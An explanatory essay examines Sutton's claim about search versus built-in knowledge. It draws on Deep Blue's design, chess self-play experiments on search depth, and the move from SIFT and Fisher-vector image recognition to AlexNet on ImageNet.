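Deep Blue was still closer to Shannon's type A program than to his type B, because it did not rely on a quick judgment to discard most moves at the start. The team thought there was insufficient evidence for an aggressive form of pruning that nearly every commercial program used in the following years, so they left it out. But the search was highly selective beyond its minimum depth, and it followed forcing lines, as Shannon had recommended for type B.

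### Openings from grandmasters, endings from computation

Deep Blue also used stored information at the start and end of a game. Benjamin and three other grandmasters built an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, choosing openings that suited the machine, and Deep Blue checked every position overnight. None of the lines they prepared specifically for Kasparov came up in 1997.

When a position was not in its opening book, Deep Blue used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games, which gave each move played in them a bonus or penalty. A move scored higher if grandmasters played it often or recently, if strong players chose it, if it led to wins, and if commentators praised it. A bonus could be worth up to half a pawn. If a move had a bonus of 10 points, Deep Blue would play it unless the search found another move more than 10 points better. If one move's bonus was far larger than the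 rest, Deep Blue could play that move without searching.

This database is hard to place on either side of Sutton's contrast. It is data, and it can grow without anyone writing new chess rules. But the games record expert players' decisions, and the designers chose by hand how to combine the statistics.

The endgame databases came from exhaustive computation by other programmers rather than from human experience of endgames. They covered every position with five or fewer pieces, counting pawns, and some with six, and used one bit per position to record whether a given side would lose. They barely mattered against Kasparov, because only the fourth game of 1997 came near an ending that needed them, and the chips already contained enough patterns to recognise the likely draws.

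### What changed between the two matches

The 1997 machine had more speed and more knowledge than the 1996 one, and both had far more of each than Deep Thought. Campbell and colleagues give these figures:

| | Deep Thought, 1988 | Deep Blue, 1996 | Deep Blue, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 2–6 | 216 | 480 |
| Positions a second | 0.7–2 million | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
| Groups of features | 4 | 32 | 38 |
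| Individual features | – | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |

During the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second in searches that lasted more than a minute. The often-quoted figure of 200 million is near the top of the machine's range.

The redesigned chip had a new evaluation function, with many additions that addressed specific problems found in the 1996 games and in practice against Benjamin. Benjamin had beaten a smaller version of Deep Blue 2–0 before the first match, which helped persuade the team to hire him. The new chip could also detect repeated positions and generate attacking moves, and it ran slightly faster.

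The machine's usable knowledge grew more than the feature count suggests. Campbell recalled that in 1996 the team had not been sure how to use some patterns already on the chip and had given them no value. The team also reworked existing features, including those for king safety and rooks on files, after tests suggested that the old versions needed more context to be useful.

After 1996 the team judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on evaluation. They left the code that divided the search among the chips largely alone, although it was very inefficient. Campbell and colleagues estimated the full machine's efficiency at roughly 8% in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones, so 480 chips did the useful work of about 40 to 60. Hsu thought more software work could have made the system two to four times faster. The team's choice shows that they expected a larger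 gain from evaluation, but it does not show that they were right, because the machine's speed also rose.

The sixth game of 1997 is a slightly better comparison. Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn and an attack on Kasparov's king. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that commercial programs given the same position would win back another pawn, let the attack go and lose. Deep Blue was two pawns' worth of material behind, but it counted the attack as worth about three pawns and so rated itself a pawn ahead. Hsu thought the 1996 version would have lost too, because it gave king safety too little weight. His account supports the team's view that knowledge mattered, but Hsu was a designer speaking from memory, and the commercial programs were also far slower than Deep Blue.

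More knowledge did not always help. Hsu said that before the match the team had raised the king-safety weights so far that the scores hit their maximum, and the machine could not distinguish a bad position from a terrible one. He linked this to some odd play around the kings in the first game.

### How simple was it?

Sutton wrote that "a simpler, search-based approach with special hardware and software" had beaten methods that relied on human understanding of chess. Deep Blue was search-based, but it is hard to call it simple when it had some 8,000 hand-selected features, openings prepared by four grandmasters, and a chip that devoted more logic to evaluating positions than to generating moves. In a reply to Sutton, Michael Nielsen, who described himself as a non-expert outsider, called Deep Blue a hybrid of deep chess knowledge and massive search, and used the rook rule as his example.

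Sutton's reading is strongest if "simpler" means simpler than programs such as Botvinnik's Pioneer, which used knowledge to form plans and decide which few moves to consider. Deep Blue used its knowledge mostly to score the position at the end of each line, and its search chose a move by comparing those scores. Campbell said this made chess programs surprisingly robust. Even with terrible errors in the code, the machine usually played something reasonable, because the search still protected its material. A planning program has no such protection against a serious error in its rules.

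The project's history also supports Sutton's view. Hsu and his fellow students began by asking what speed alone could do. Deep Thought, which had only four groups of features plus some software adjustments, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. The team added most of the chess knowledge later, to get from that level to beating Kasparov.

Even the 1997 redesign illustrates Sutton's point about competing uses of researchers' time, since the team worked on evaluation instead of pursuing a possible two- to fourfold speedup. But his other argument, that knowledge makes a method less able to use computation, fits Deep Blue poorly. Extra patterns on the chip did not slow the search, and Hsu said that deeper search increased the effect of the knowledge.

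Deep Blue is also an awkward example of a general method. Alpha-beta search works for many games, but Campbell said that even a slight change to how a pawn moves would have stopped the machine from working and might have required new hardware. A human grandmaster would adapt easily to such a change.

The designers came to different views about how much of the knowledge they had needed. In 1999 Hsu wrote that speed alone had apparently not been enough. By his 2005 interview, ordinary PC programs with less chess knowledge were holding their own against Kasparov and other top players, and he said it was "not clear you need that kind of chess knowledge" and that beating Kasparov might not require a machine as complicated as Deep Blue.

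## Chess experiments that varied search depth and chess knowledge separately

The 1997 match could not show how much speed and chess knowledge each contributed. Researchers had been trying to measure the two separately since the early 1980s by having two versions of one program play each other. The versions had either the same evaluation function and different search depths, or the same depth and different evaluation functions. The score gave the difference in strength.

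### Belle against copies of itself

Ken Thompson began these experiments with Belle. He limited one copy to a fixed number of plies, let the other search one ply deeper, and had them play 20 games. The four-ply copy took 16 of the 20 points from the three-ply copy, a score of 80%. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating difference:

400 × log₁₀(0.8 / 0.2) = 400 × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 241 points

The five-ply copy then took 14.5 points from the four-ply copy, which is worth about 168.

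Accounts of Belle put the average gain per extra ply at 200, 217, 246 or 250 rating points because they draw on different experiments and calculations. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists two sets of games between copies of Belle. In the set published in 1982, copies searched three to eight plies and played only opponents searching one ply more or less, and the average gain was 246 points. In the set published in 1983, copies searching four to nine plies all played one another, and the average was 217. Heinz's "roughly 200" is a rounded summary of both. The figure of 250 comes from a rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as long, it requires about two and a half doublings and should add about 250 points.

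Other researchers repeated the experiment with their own programs. Two of them varied speed or thinking time instead of depth:

| Program | Year | What varied | Games per match | Average gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3–8 plies | 20 | 246 per ply |
| Belle | 1983 | 4–9 plies | 20 | 217 per ply |
| TechMate | 1988 | thinking time | 32 or more | 156 per doubling |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4–9 plies | 16 | 195 per ply |
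| Zugzwang | 1994 | search speed | 50 | 109 per doubling |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 3–9 plies | 20 | 228 per ply |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3–9 plies | 80 | about 200 per ply |

Most people expected each extra ply to help less than the one before, an effect known as diminishing returns. The second Belle experiment gave a slight hint of this from six plies onward. But Zugzwang's gains did not shrink over nine doublings of speed, and The Turk's scores rose a little after six plies.

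Heinz argued that none of these experiments had enough games to settle the question. The standard error of a program that scores a fraction *w* of the points over *n* games is roughly √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*). For the five-ply Belle, which scored 72.5% over 20 games, that is 10 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore about 53% to 92%, which corresponds to a gain of about 20 to 425 Elo points. Matches this short could not have revealed a fall from 240 points per ply to 150. Heinz estimated that a reliable test would need at least 1,000 games per match.

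### Seventeen thousand games with Fritz 6

Heinz ran such a test on several PCs over a few months from December 1999. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs. At his request, its makers added a way to handicap one copy. Fritz chose opening positions at random from its own book and played each one twice, with colours reversed. Heinz turned off Fritz's endgame databases and its ability to learn from earlier games.

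He first had Fritz play 2,500 games against an identical copy, both searching eight plies, to check that the opening book was fair. White scored 51.4%, close enough to even. Then he ran seven matches, 14,650 games in all, in which one copy searched a ply deeper than the other:

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
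| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The twelfth ply added half as much playing strength as the seventh. The 95% ranges for the first two matches lie entirely above those for the last four, so the decline is unlikely to be luck. As both copies searched deeper, the deeper copy won less and drew more, but lost about as often.

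Heinz could not determine the exact shape of the decline. The figures would also fit one constant gain up to eight plies and a smaller constant gain after that, although he thought this highly unlikely because the scores fell so steadily. He tested only one program and proposed repeating the experiment with others.

These depths are also nominal, because Fritz extended some lines and cut others short, as it would in a normal game. A 12-ply search therefore did not cover every line to 12 plies, so Fritz's plies are not directly comparable with Belle's.

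Counting positions avoids this problem. A later experiment with the program Houdini 3 fixed the number of positions each copy could search per move and then doubled it 11 times. The first doubling, from 2,000 positions to 4,000, added 303 Elo points. Each later doubling added less than the one before, but the last, from about 2 million to 4 million, still added a substantial 79. This supports part (a) of Sutton's claim, that a general method keeps improving with more computation, though each further gain takes more of it.

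### Why earlier experiments missed the decline

Three years before Heinz's test, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta (1997) noted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that extra depth brought shrinking gains in Othello and checkers, while chess programs kept scoring about 80% for each extra ply. They argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs searching nine plies or fewer make so many mistakes that they hide the effect.

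Invented figures show how that could happen. Suppose a program makes a serious mistake on 4% of its moves and each extra ply halves that rate. In a 65-move game, it has a 93% chance of making at least one serious mistake. That chance falls to 73% with one extra ply, 48% with two and 28% with three. After the first halving, most games still contain mistakes, so the deeper program still gets chances to win. Once mistakes become rare, many games contain none and end in draws. Heinz's results fit this pattern, with draws rising from 30% to 52%.

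Heinz did not accept the Alberta group's argument as they had made it, because he doubted that their evidence would pass a strict statistical test. The checkers evidence, which came from the program Chinook, had a similar weakness. Chinook's developers had concluded that extra search eventually stops being worthwhile. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checkers 1994*, a post on a computer-chess forum, calculated that Chinook's 40-game matches were too short for their results to be statistically significant. He still thought the developers' conclusion was probably right.

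Another kind of experiment measures how often a program's choice of best move changes when it searches one ply deeper. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn tested the program Crafty on 347 positions in 1997 and found that the rate stayed at 15–17% between 9 and 14 plies. Heinz got a similar result with his own program up to 16 plies.

This can be consistent with diminishing returns, because a new move may be only slightly better than the old one, or no better. Self-play measures how many points the changes are worth, so it is the better guide to playing strength.

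### Why self-play can overstate the gain

Two copies of one program evaluate positions in exactly the same way. When they play each other, the copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything the other finds and a little more, so almost any difference in their play favours it. An opponent with a different evaluation function may account for something that both copies miss. One more ply would not necessarily have helped Cray Blitz in the positions that David Levy chose against it.

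Deep Blue's history allows a rough check. Hsu gives Deep Thought a rating of just over 2650 on the US scale, from 25 games in 1988. It searched between 0.7 and 2 million positions a second, and Deep Blue averaged 126 million in its longer searches in 1997. That is six to seven and a half doublings. At 100 points per doubling, the extra speed should have raised the rating to at least 3250, before counting the added chess knowledge.

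Kasparov was rated about 2815. A machine rated 3250 would be expected to score about 5.5 out of 6 against him, but Deep Blue scored 3.5. Hsu put its performance rating at about 2875, based on only six games. The shortfall is large even allowing for the small sample and the difference between the US and international rating scales. Diminishing returns could explain some of it, and the difference between a program playing a copy of itself and playing Kasparov could explain some of the rest.

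### Hitech against a version with less knowledge

In *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs* (1990), Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling varied both search depth and chess knowledge. They compared Berliner's machine Hitech with Lotech, a version with much of its chess knowledge removed. Each version played at six depths, from four to nine plies. Every pair of the 12 combinations played a 16-game match, 1,056 games in total.

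They reported that once both versions searched deep enough to handle ordinary tactics, Hitech beat Lotech almost every time at equal depth. They concluded that a small increase in depth could not make up for a large gap in knowledge, and that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future.

The experiment can also help show whether search and knowledge substitute for or reinforce each other. If they substitute, a program with little knowledge should gain more from an extra ply, because the search finds what the missing knowledge would have provided. If they reinforce each other, the program with more knowledge should gain more, because it makes better use of the positions it reaches.

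Lotech gained 232 points per ply and Hitech 195, which suggests that search depth can substitute for chess knowledge. At those rates, Lotech would have gained about 185 points on Hitech between four and nine plies. But each match had only 16 games, so Heinz's criticism applies here as much as it does to Belle. The 37-point difference per ply could easily be chance, and so could some of the detail in the equal-depth results.

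Guid and Bratko (2007) used far more data, giving Crafty, Rybka and Shredder more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. Like Hyatt and Newborn, they tracked how the programs' choices changed with depth instead of having the programs play games. The rate at which returns diminished depended on the quality of the program's evaluation function, how far ahead one side was and, to some extent, the stage of the game. A figure such as "200 points per ply" is therefore specific to one program and its evaluation function.

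### The trade-off curve

*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) plots search against knowledge, with each curve connecting the combinations that give the same playing strength.

A program with perfect knowledge could evaluate every position correctly, so it would need to search only its own possible moves. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would need no knowledge beyond the rules, because each line finishes in a win, a loss or a draw. Neither is possible for a game like chess, so real programs combine incomplete knowledge with limited search.

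A passed pawn shows how a program can move along the curve by substituting chess knowledge for search depth, or the reverse. Suppose a pawn needs four more moves to become a queen and the enemy king is too far away to catch it. A program without a rule for this must search at least seven plies, four moves by the pawn and three replies, to see the new queen. Deep Blue's chip had a circuit that recognised the situation immediately.

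Knowledge of king safety is harder to replace with deeper search. An attack may take 20 plies to produce a checkmate or win a piece. A program that searches 12 plies and has no rule about exposed kings will not detect the danger until much of the damage is done.

Junghanns and Schaeffer supported their curve with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers, using a new measure they called the "noisy oracle". In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source of correct answers, and a noisy oracle is one that is sometimes wrong at random. The idea suits the problem because an evaluation function is also sometimes wrong, and better knowledge makes it wrong less often.

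The published chess results, in which strength rose steadily with search depth, seemed to contradict their curve. They argued that those results were misleading and reflected properties of chess and chess programs rather than the general relation between search and knowledge. Heinz's later experiment supports their main point that returns from deeper search diminish in chess, although it did not vary knowledge.

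### Hsu's slowed chip

Early in 1997, a faulty test set-up gave the Deep Blue team an accidental experiment. One chess chip was running at 70% of its normal clock speed and, because of a hardware bug, at only 10–20% of its normal efficiency. It therefore searched at 7–14% of its usual speed, or roughly 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second. According to Hsu, this was about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC.

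The team played the chip against two of the top commercial programs on such a PC, and it won all 10 games. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that the chip was at least 200 Elo points stronger in games between machines. This roughly agrees with the Elo formula, under which a program exactly 200 points stronger scores about 76% on average. If no game could end in a draw, that program would win 10 in a row about 6% of the time.

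The team then played 30 more games, using either the single chip or Deep Blue Jr., a version of the machine that ran on one workstation. Over all 40 games the chips scored 95%. Hsu estimated that this put them 300 to 500 rating points above the PC programs, depending on the formula.

The first 10 games are good evidence that something other than speed mattered, because speed was roughly equal. The most obvious candidate is the chip's large evaluation function. However, the chip also had its own way of searching captures and checks, and the PC programs differed from it in many other ways. Nobody removed part of the chip's evaluation function and replayed the games. The later 30 games are weaker evidence about knowledge, because some of them used Deep Blue Jr. with its full set of chips.

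Hsu warned that the rating had no bearing on real playing strength. The commercial programs had serious weaknesses in how they evaluated positions, and the chips repeatedly exploited the same ones. A different opponent might not have had those weaknesses. Self-play has a similar problem, since a rating gap depends partly on the opponents.

Deep Blue Jr. also played the grandmasters working on the project, who had an average rating in the high 2500s. It outscored them by more than three to one, and Hsu estimated from this that its rating was above 2700, enough for the world's top ten. He found these games more interesting than the wins over PC programs, since the grandmasters did not share the programs' weaknesses. But the games did not test knowledge alone, because Deep Blue Jr. was also very fast.

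### Setting the weights automatically

Adding a feature to an evaluation function helps only if its weight is about right. Campbell and colleagues wrote that Deep Blue had so many features that tuning their relative weights became difficult, which raises the question of how good the hand-set weights were.

Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher, had developed a method for learning from experts' choices in backgammon. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, he trained a neural network on pairs of alternatives, using the expert's judgement of which was better as the correct answer, so the expert never had to score either one.

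The same approach works for a chess evaluation function. Suppose a grandmaster plays a move that keeps the pawns in front of the king, but the program gives a score 10 points higher to a move that wins a little space and exposes the king. The tuning procedure then slightly raises the weight for the king's shelter or lowers the weight for space. Over thousands of positions, these small corrections move the weights toward values that would make the program choose the experts' moves more often.

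Tesauro automatically tuned Deep Blue's king-shelter weights and found that the designers had set them too low by hand. The chip already detected the relevant patterns, so correcting the weights improved its chess knowledge without adding circuits or slowing the search. Experiments with hand-tuned programs may therefore understate what chess knowledge can contribute, because some of the knowledge in a program can have the wrong weight.

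In 1987 the Deep Thought team adjusted their evaluation function's weights to match the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. They found that choosing the same moves as grandmasters was not quite the same as playing strongly. They also got better weights when the program searched deeper during tuning. Search and knowledge reinforced each other here, because more computation produced a better evaluation function.

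### When knowledge is worth its cost

On a PC, using more chess knowledge leaves less time for search, so the knowledge has to make up for the lost search. The Houdini figures give a rough idea of when it does. If new evaluation terms would add 150 Elo points at the same number of positions searched, but double the time per position, the program has to halve its search. At 4,000 positions a move, that lowers its rating by 303 points, so it ends up about 150 points weaker. At 4 million positions a move, the loss is only 79 points, so it ends up about 70 points stronger.

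Under these assumptions, faster computers make adding knowledge more worthwhile, which runs against part (c) of Sutton's claim, that built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that scale. But the calculation assumes that the new terms are worth 150 points at every depth. If search substitutes for them, as Lotech's larger gains per ply suggest, their value shrinks as the program gets faster, and the advantage may disappear. The result also depends on the kind of knowledge. A rule about runaway pawns loses its value once the search is deep enough to see the promotion, while a rule about a long attack on the king can stay useful at much greater depths.

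*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that Fruit, an open-source PC program, used a rather simple evaluation function, searched deeper as a result, and beat many competitors. Unlike Deep Blue, its rivals lost search depth with every evaluation term they added, and the added knowledge was not worth the lost depth.

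## The contest record in image recognition, from hand-designed features to AlexNet

Until 2012, the leading image-recognition systems relied on features that people had designed, as Deep Blue did, but a training procedure set most of the image-recognition systems' weights.

### Describing a patch by its edges

A program receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness or colour. Those numbers change when the light changes or the camera moves, even if the object stays the same. A useful feature should change little in such cases but still differ between a wheel and an ear.

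Most of AlexNet's rivals used SIFT. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, set out how it turns the edges in a small patch into numbers:

1. At each of 16 × 16 points in the patch, the program works out how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction.
2. It divides the points into a 4 × 4 grid of cells. Within each cell it sorts the changes into eight directions and adds up their strengths, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
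3. It scales the 128 numbers so that their squares add up to one.
4. It cuts any number above 0.2 down to 0.2 and scales them all again.

Each step makes the result less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the image. An edge can shift by up to four points and still count toward the same cell. Brightening the whole patch by a fixed amount has no effect, because the program uses only differences in brightness. Doubling the contrast doubles every difference, and step 3 cancels the doubling. Step 4 limits the influence of a few very strong edges, which glare or a saturated camera can produce.

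Lowe took the idea from a model of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle but tolerate small shifts in position. He chose the details by experiment. In a test that matched patches against a database of 40,000 others, accuracy improved as the descriptions became finer, up to a 4 × 4 grid with eight directions. Beyond that, accuracy could fall because finer descriptions were more sensitive to distortion. He found the 0.2 limit by photographing the same solid objects under different lighting.

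A related feature set, HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), also counts edge directions, but over a regular grid covering a whole object or image.

### From thousands of patches to one list of numbers

Image classifiers usually computed SIFT descriptors at regular intervals across the picture. A patch every four pixels gives more than 3,000 descriptors for a 256 × 256 image. A classifier needs a single list of numbers for each image, always of the same length.

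The most common solution was the "bag of visual words", which *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, by Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, describes as the standard starting point. The program first groups similar patches from the training images to build a vocabulary of typical patches. For each new image, it matches every patch to the closest typical patch and counts how often each typical patch occurs. The counts ignore where the patches were in the image, much as a word count ignores word order.

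Fisher vectors keep more information. Suppose, to simplify, that each patch has only one measurement, and that one typical patch has a value of 10 and a usual spread of 2. One image has three patches near it, with values 11, 12 and 13, and another has three with values 7, 8 and 9. A bag of words records a count of three for both images. A Fisher vector also records the patches' average difference from the typical value, measured in spreads. This is +1 for the first image and −1 for the second, so the classifier can tell them apart. It also records whether the patches vary more or less than usual.

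This detail makes the list very long. *A Practical Guide to CNNs and Fisher Vectors for Image Instance Retrieval* (2015) describes a set-up that compresses each SIFT description from 128 numbers to 64 and uses 256 typical patches. Each image then has 64 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 numbers, compared with 256 for a bag of words with the same vocabulary. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a larger version that keeps 80 numbers per patch and treats eight areas of the image separately, for a total of about 328,000.

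The last step is a linear classifier. For each category, it multiplies every number in the list by a weight specific to that number and category, then adds the products to get a score. The program's five guesses are the categories with the highest scores.

| Step | How developers set it |
|---|---|
| SIFT description of each patch | By hand, with experiments to choose the details |
| Compression of each description | Fitted to training images, without labels |
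| Vocabulary of typical patches | Fitted to training images, without labels |
| Fisher vector calculation | By hand, from statistical theory |
| Classifier weights | Trained on labelled images |

The older systems learned a good deal from data, but the labels affected only the final step. If a system confused two breeds of dog, training could change the classifier's weights but not the SIFT descriptions. SIFT as Lowe designed it uses only brightness, so a classifier built on it alone could never learn that colour separates two categories. Some teams added colour features by hand for this reason.

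### PASCAL VOC and the making of ImageNet

Teams developed and compared these methods on the older PASCAL VOC contest, which began in 2005 and covered everyday categories such as cars, dogs and sofas. For example, the Xerox team behind the Fisher vector presented results on the 2007 and 2010 VOC contests alongside its first ImageNet entry in Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink's *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*. Fisher vectors became one of the strongest methods that used handcrafted features, and *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) still counted them among the best ways to extract features.

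Fei-Fei Li began planning a much larger collection in 2006. Her team took its list of categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. WordNet has about 80,000 such groups, and the team hoped to find 500 to 1,000 good images for most of them.

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe sending each group's names to several image search engines. Because the engines limited the number of results, the team also added related words ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave over 10,000 candidate images per group on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

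The team then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check each image against a definition. Several people voted on each image, with more votes for harder categories. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that an image showed a cat, but only 83% confidence that it showed a Burmese cat. Other people rechecked a sample of 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correct.

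By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and by August 2014 it had 14.2 million in 21,841. An earlier collection, TinyImages, had 80 million images, but they were only 32 pixels square, and between 75% and 90% of them probably did not match their labels. In an early test, Deng and colleagues recognised animals by finding the most similar images in a collection, and got better results with cleaned images than with raw search results.

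The contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. In 2012 these included 120 breeds of dog, while PASCAL VOC had one category for all dogs. The organisers collected and labelled new images for testing, so no team could have trained on them.

The number of labelled images mattered because a system with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, can fit its training images without learning anything that works on new ones, a problem known as overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues described this problem in terms of information. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, about five for every bit. Most earlier collections had only tens of thousands of labelled images, so the shortage of information would have been far worse.

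### The contests of 2010 and 2011

Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest, in 2010. A team led by NEC Labs America won with a top-5 error of 28.2%, combining SIFT with a second handcrafted feature that compares each pixel with its neighbours. Xerox came second with Fisher vectors, at 33.6%, and the weakest entry had an error of 78.7%.

Only four teams entered in 2011, and Xerox won with an error rate of 25.8%. Part of the improvement came from using much longer lists of numbers to describe each image. Sánchez and Perronnin (2011), in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, found that the length of the list mattered more as the training set grew. Their lists had about 100,000 numbers each. At four bytes per number, the lists for 1.2 million images would take up about 480 gigabytes, so the researchers compressed the data by a factor of 64 to 128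 with little loss of accuracy.

Sánchez and Perronnin's linear classifier used 100,000 numbers per image and 1,000 categories, so it had 100 million weights, more than AlexNet's 60 million parameters. Like AlexNet, their system improved with more training data and a larger model. Part (a) of Sutton's claim, that a method keeps improving with scale, was therefore also true of systems with handcrafted features, at least over the range they tested.

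In 2012 the best Fisher vector entry had an error of 26.2%, and Xerox's error was 27.1%, slightly worse than the year before. That looks like the levelling-off in part (b), but the evidence is thin because it covers only three contests and the organisers changed some of the categories each year. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog, which may have made the task harder.

### Inside AlexNet

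AlexNet passes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, through eight layers. The first five are convolutional.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and covers a small square of the image in all three colours. The network multiplies each of the 363 numbers in a square by the matching weight and adds up the products. The result is large when the square resembles the filter's pattern. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large result where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one.

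The network then moves the filter four pixels at a time, repeating the calculation at each of 3,025 positions (55 × 55) to cover the image. The 96 filters together produce 290,400 results. The second layer applies its own filters to these results, so it can detect combinations of edges, and later layers detect combinations of those combinations.

After three of the convolutional layers, the network pools its results by keeping only the largest number in each 3 × 3 group. Because the groups start two places apart, the first pooling step turns each 55 × 55 grid into a 27 × 27 grid. Pooling reduces the calculation that follows and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less, as SIFT's cells do.

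The last three layers are fully connected, so every output depends on every input. The final one gives a score for each of the 1,000 categories, and the network converts these scores into probabilities.

### Where the 60 million parameters are

Convolution needs far fewer parameters than full connection because it reuses each filter's weights at all 3,025 positions. The first layer has 96 × (363 + 1) = 34,944 parameters, counting one extra constant per filter. If the layer were fully connected, each of its 290,400 outputs would need a weight for each of the 150,528 numbers in the image, for a total of about 43.7 billion weights, over a million times as many.

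The same arithmetic gives the size of every layer:

| Layer | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 × (11 × 11 × 3 + 1) | 34,944 | 0.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 × (5 × 5 × 48 + 1) | 307,456 | 0.5% |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 × (3 × 3 × 256 + 1) | 885,120 | 1.5% |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 × (3 × 3 × 192 + 1) | 663,936 | 1.1% |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 × (3 × 3 × 192 + 1) | 442,624 | 0.7% |
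| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 × (9,216 + 1) | 37,752,832 | 61.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 × (4,096 + 1) | 16,781,312 | 27.5% |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 × (4,096 + 1) | 4,097,000 | 6.7% |
| Total | | 60,965,224 | 100% |

The first fully connected layer has more than three fifths of AlexNet's parameters. Its 9,216 inputs are the pooled outputs of the last convolutional layer, a 6 × 6 grid for each of 256 filters.

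The convolutional layers hold only 4% of the parameters but perform 92% of the network's multiplications, which total about 724 million per image. Each convolutional weight is used in hundreds or thousands of multiplications per image, one for every position of its filter, while each fully connected weight is used in only one.

Part (c) of Sutton's claim is that built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that scale. In AlexNet, convolution, a built-in assumption about images, made it easier to use more computation. Without it, a network of that size would have been impossible to train in 2012.

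### Training it on two graphics cards

Alex Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hansen Hsu, a historian at the Computer History Museum (not the Hsu who designed Deep Blue's chips). Over about a year, Krizhevsky repeatedly adjusted the network's settings and retrained it.

The computer had two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so half of the filters ran on each, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. The second layer's filters in the table therefore take in only 48 of the first layer's 96 outputs, because of limited memory rather than any idea about images.

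Speed also determined what each unit does with its total. Earlier networks usually passed it through a curve such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which flattens out for large values. Backpropagation adjusts weights in proportion to the slope of the curve. At a total of 3, the slope of tanh is only about 0.01, so the unit's weights barely change. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope is 1 for any positive total. On a smaller image set, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than one with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

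One of AlexNet's two main methods against overfitting was dropout, which Hinton's group had recently introduced. For each training image, the program sets each output in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. A unit then cannot rely on particular other units, so it has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of them. On new images, the network uses all the units in those layers and halves their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

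The other was to make altered copies of the training images. The program cut a random 224 × 224 square out of each 256 × 256 image and sometimes flipped it left to right. This gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 possible versions of each image, although they are very similar to one another. The program also shifted the colours slightly to imitate changes in lighting.

These alterations contain domain knowledge. People know that a cat is still a cat when mirrored or seen in evening light, and Krizhevsky and colleagues passed this on to the network through its training data. SIFT's designer built similar knowledge about lighting and small shifts into a formula. Mirroring would be wrong for reading text, where it can turn a *b* into a *d*.

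The first layer learned mostly edge detectors at various angles and spacings, along with some patches of colour. On every training run, the filters on one graphics card mostly ignored colour, while those on the other responded to it. The network learned to detect edges on its own, which suggests that SIFT's designers were right to start there. It also learned to use colour, which SIFT ignores, and its later layers learned how to combine these features, a step for which older systems used a fixed calculation.

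### The results

The cleanest comparison uses the 2010 test images, because their labels are public and every system in this table faced the same pictures:

| System | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 contest (NEC) | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| SIFT with Fisher vectors (2011) | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| AlexNet, one network | 37.5% | 17.0% |

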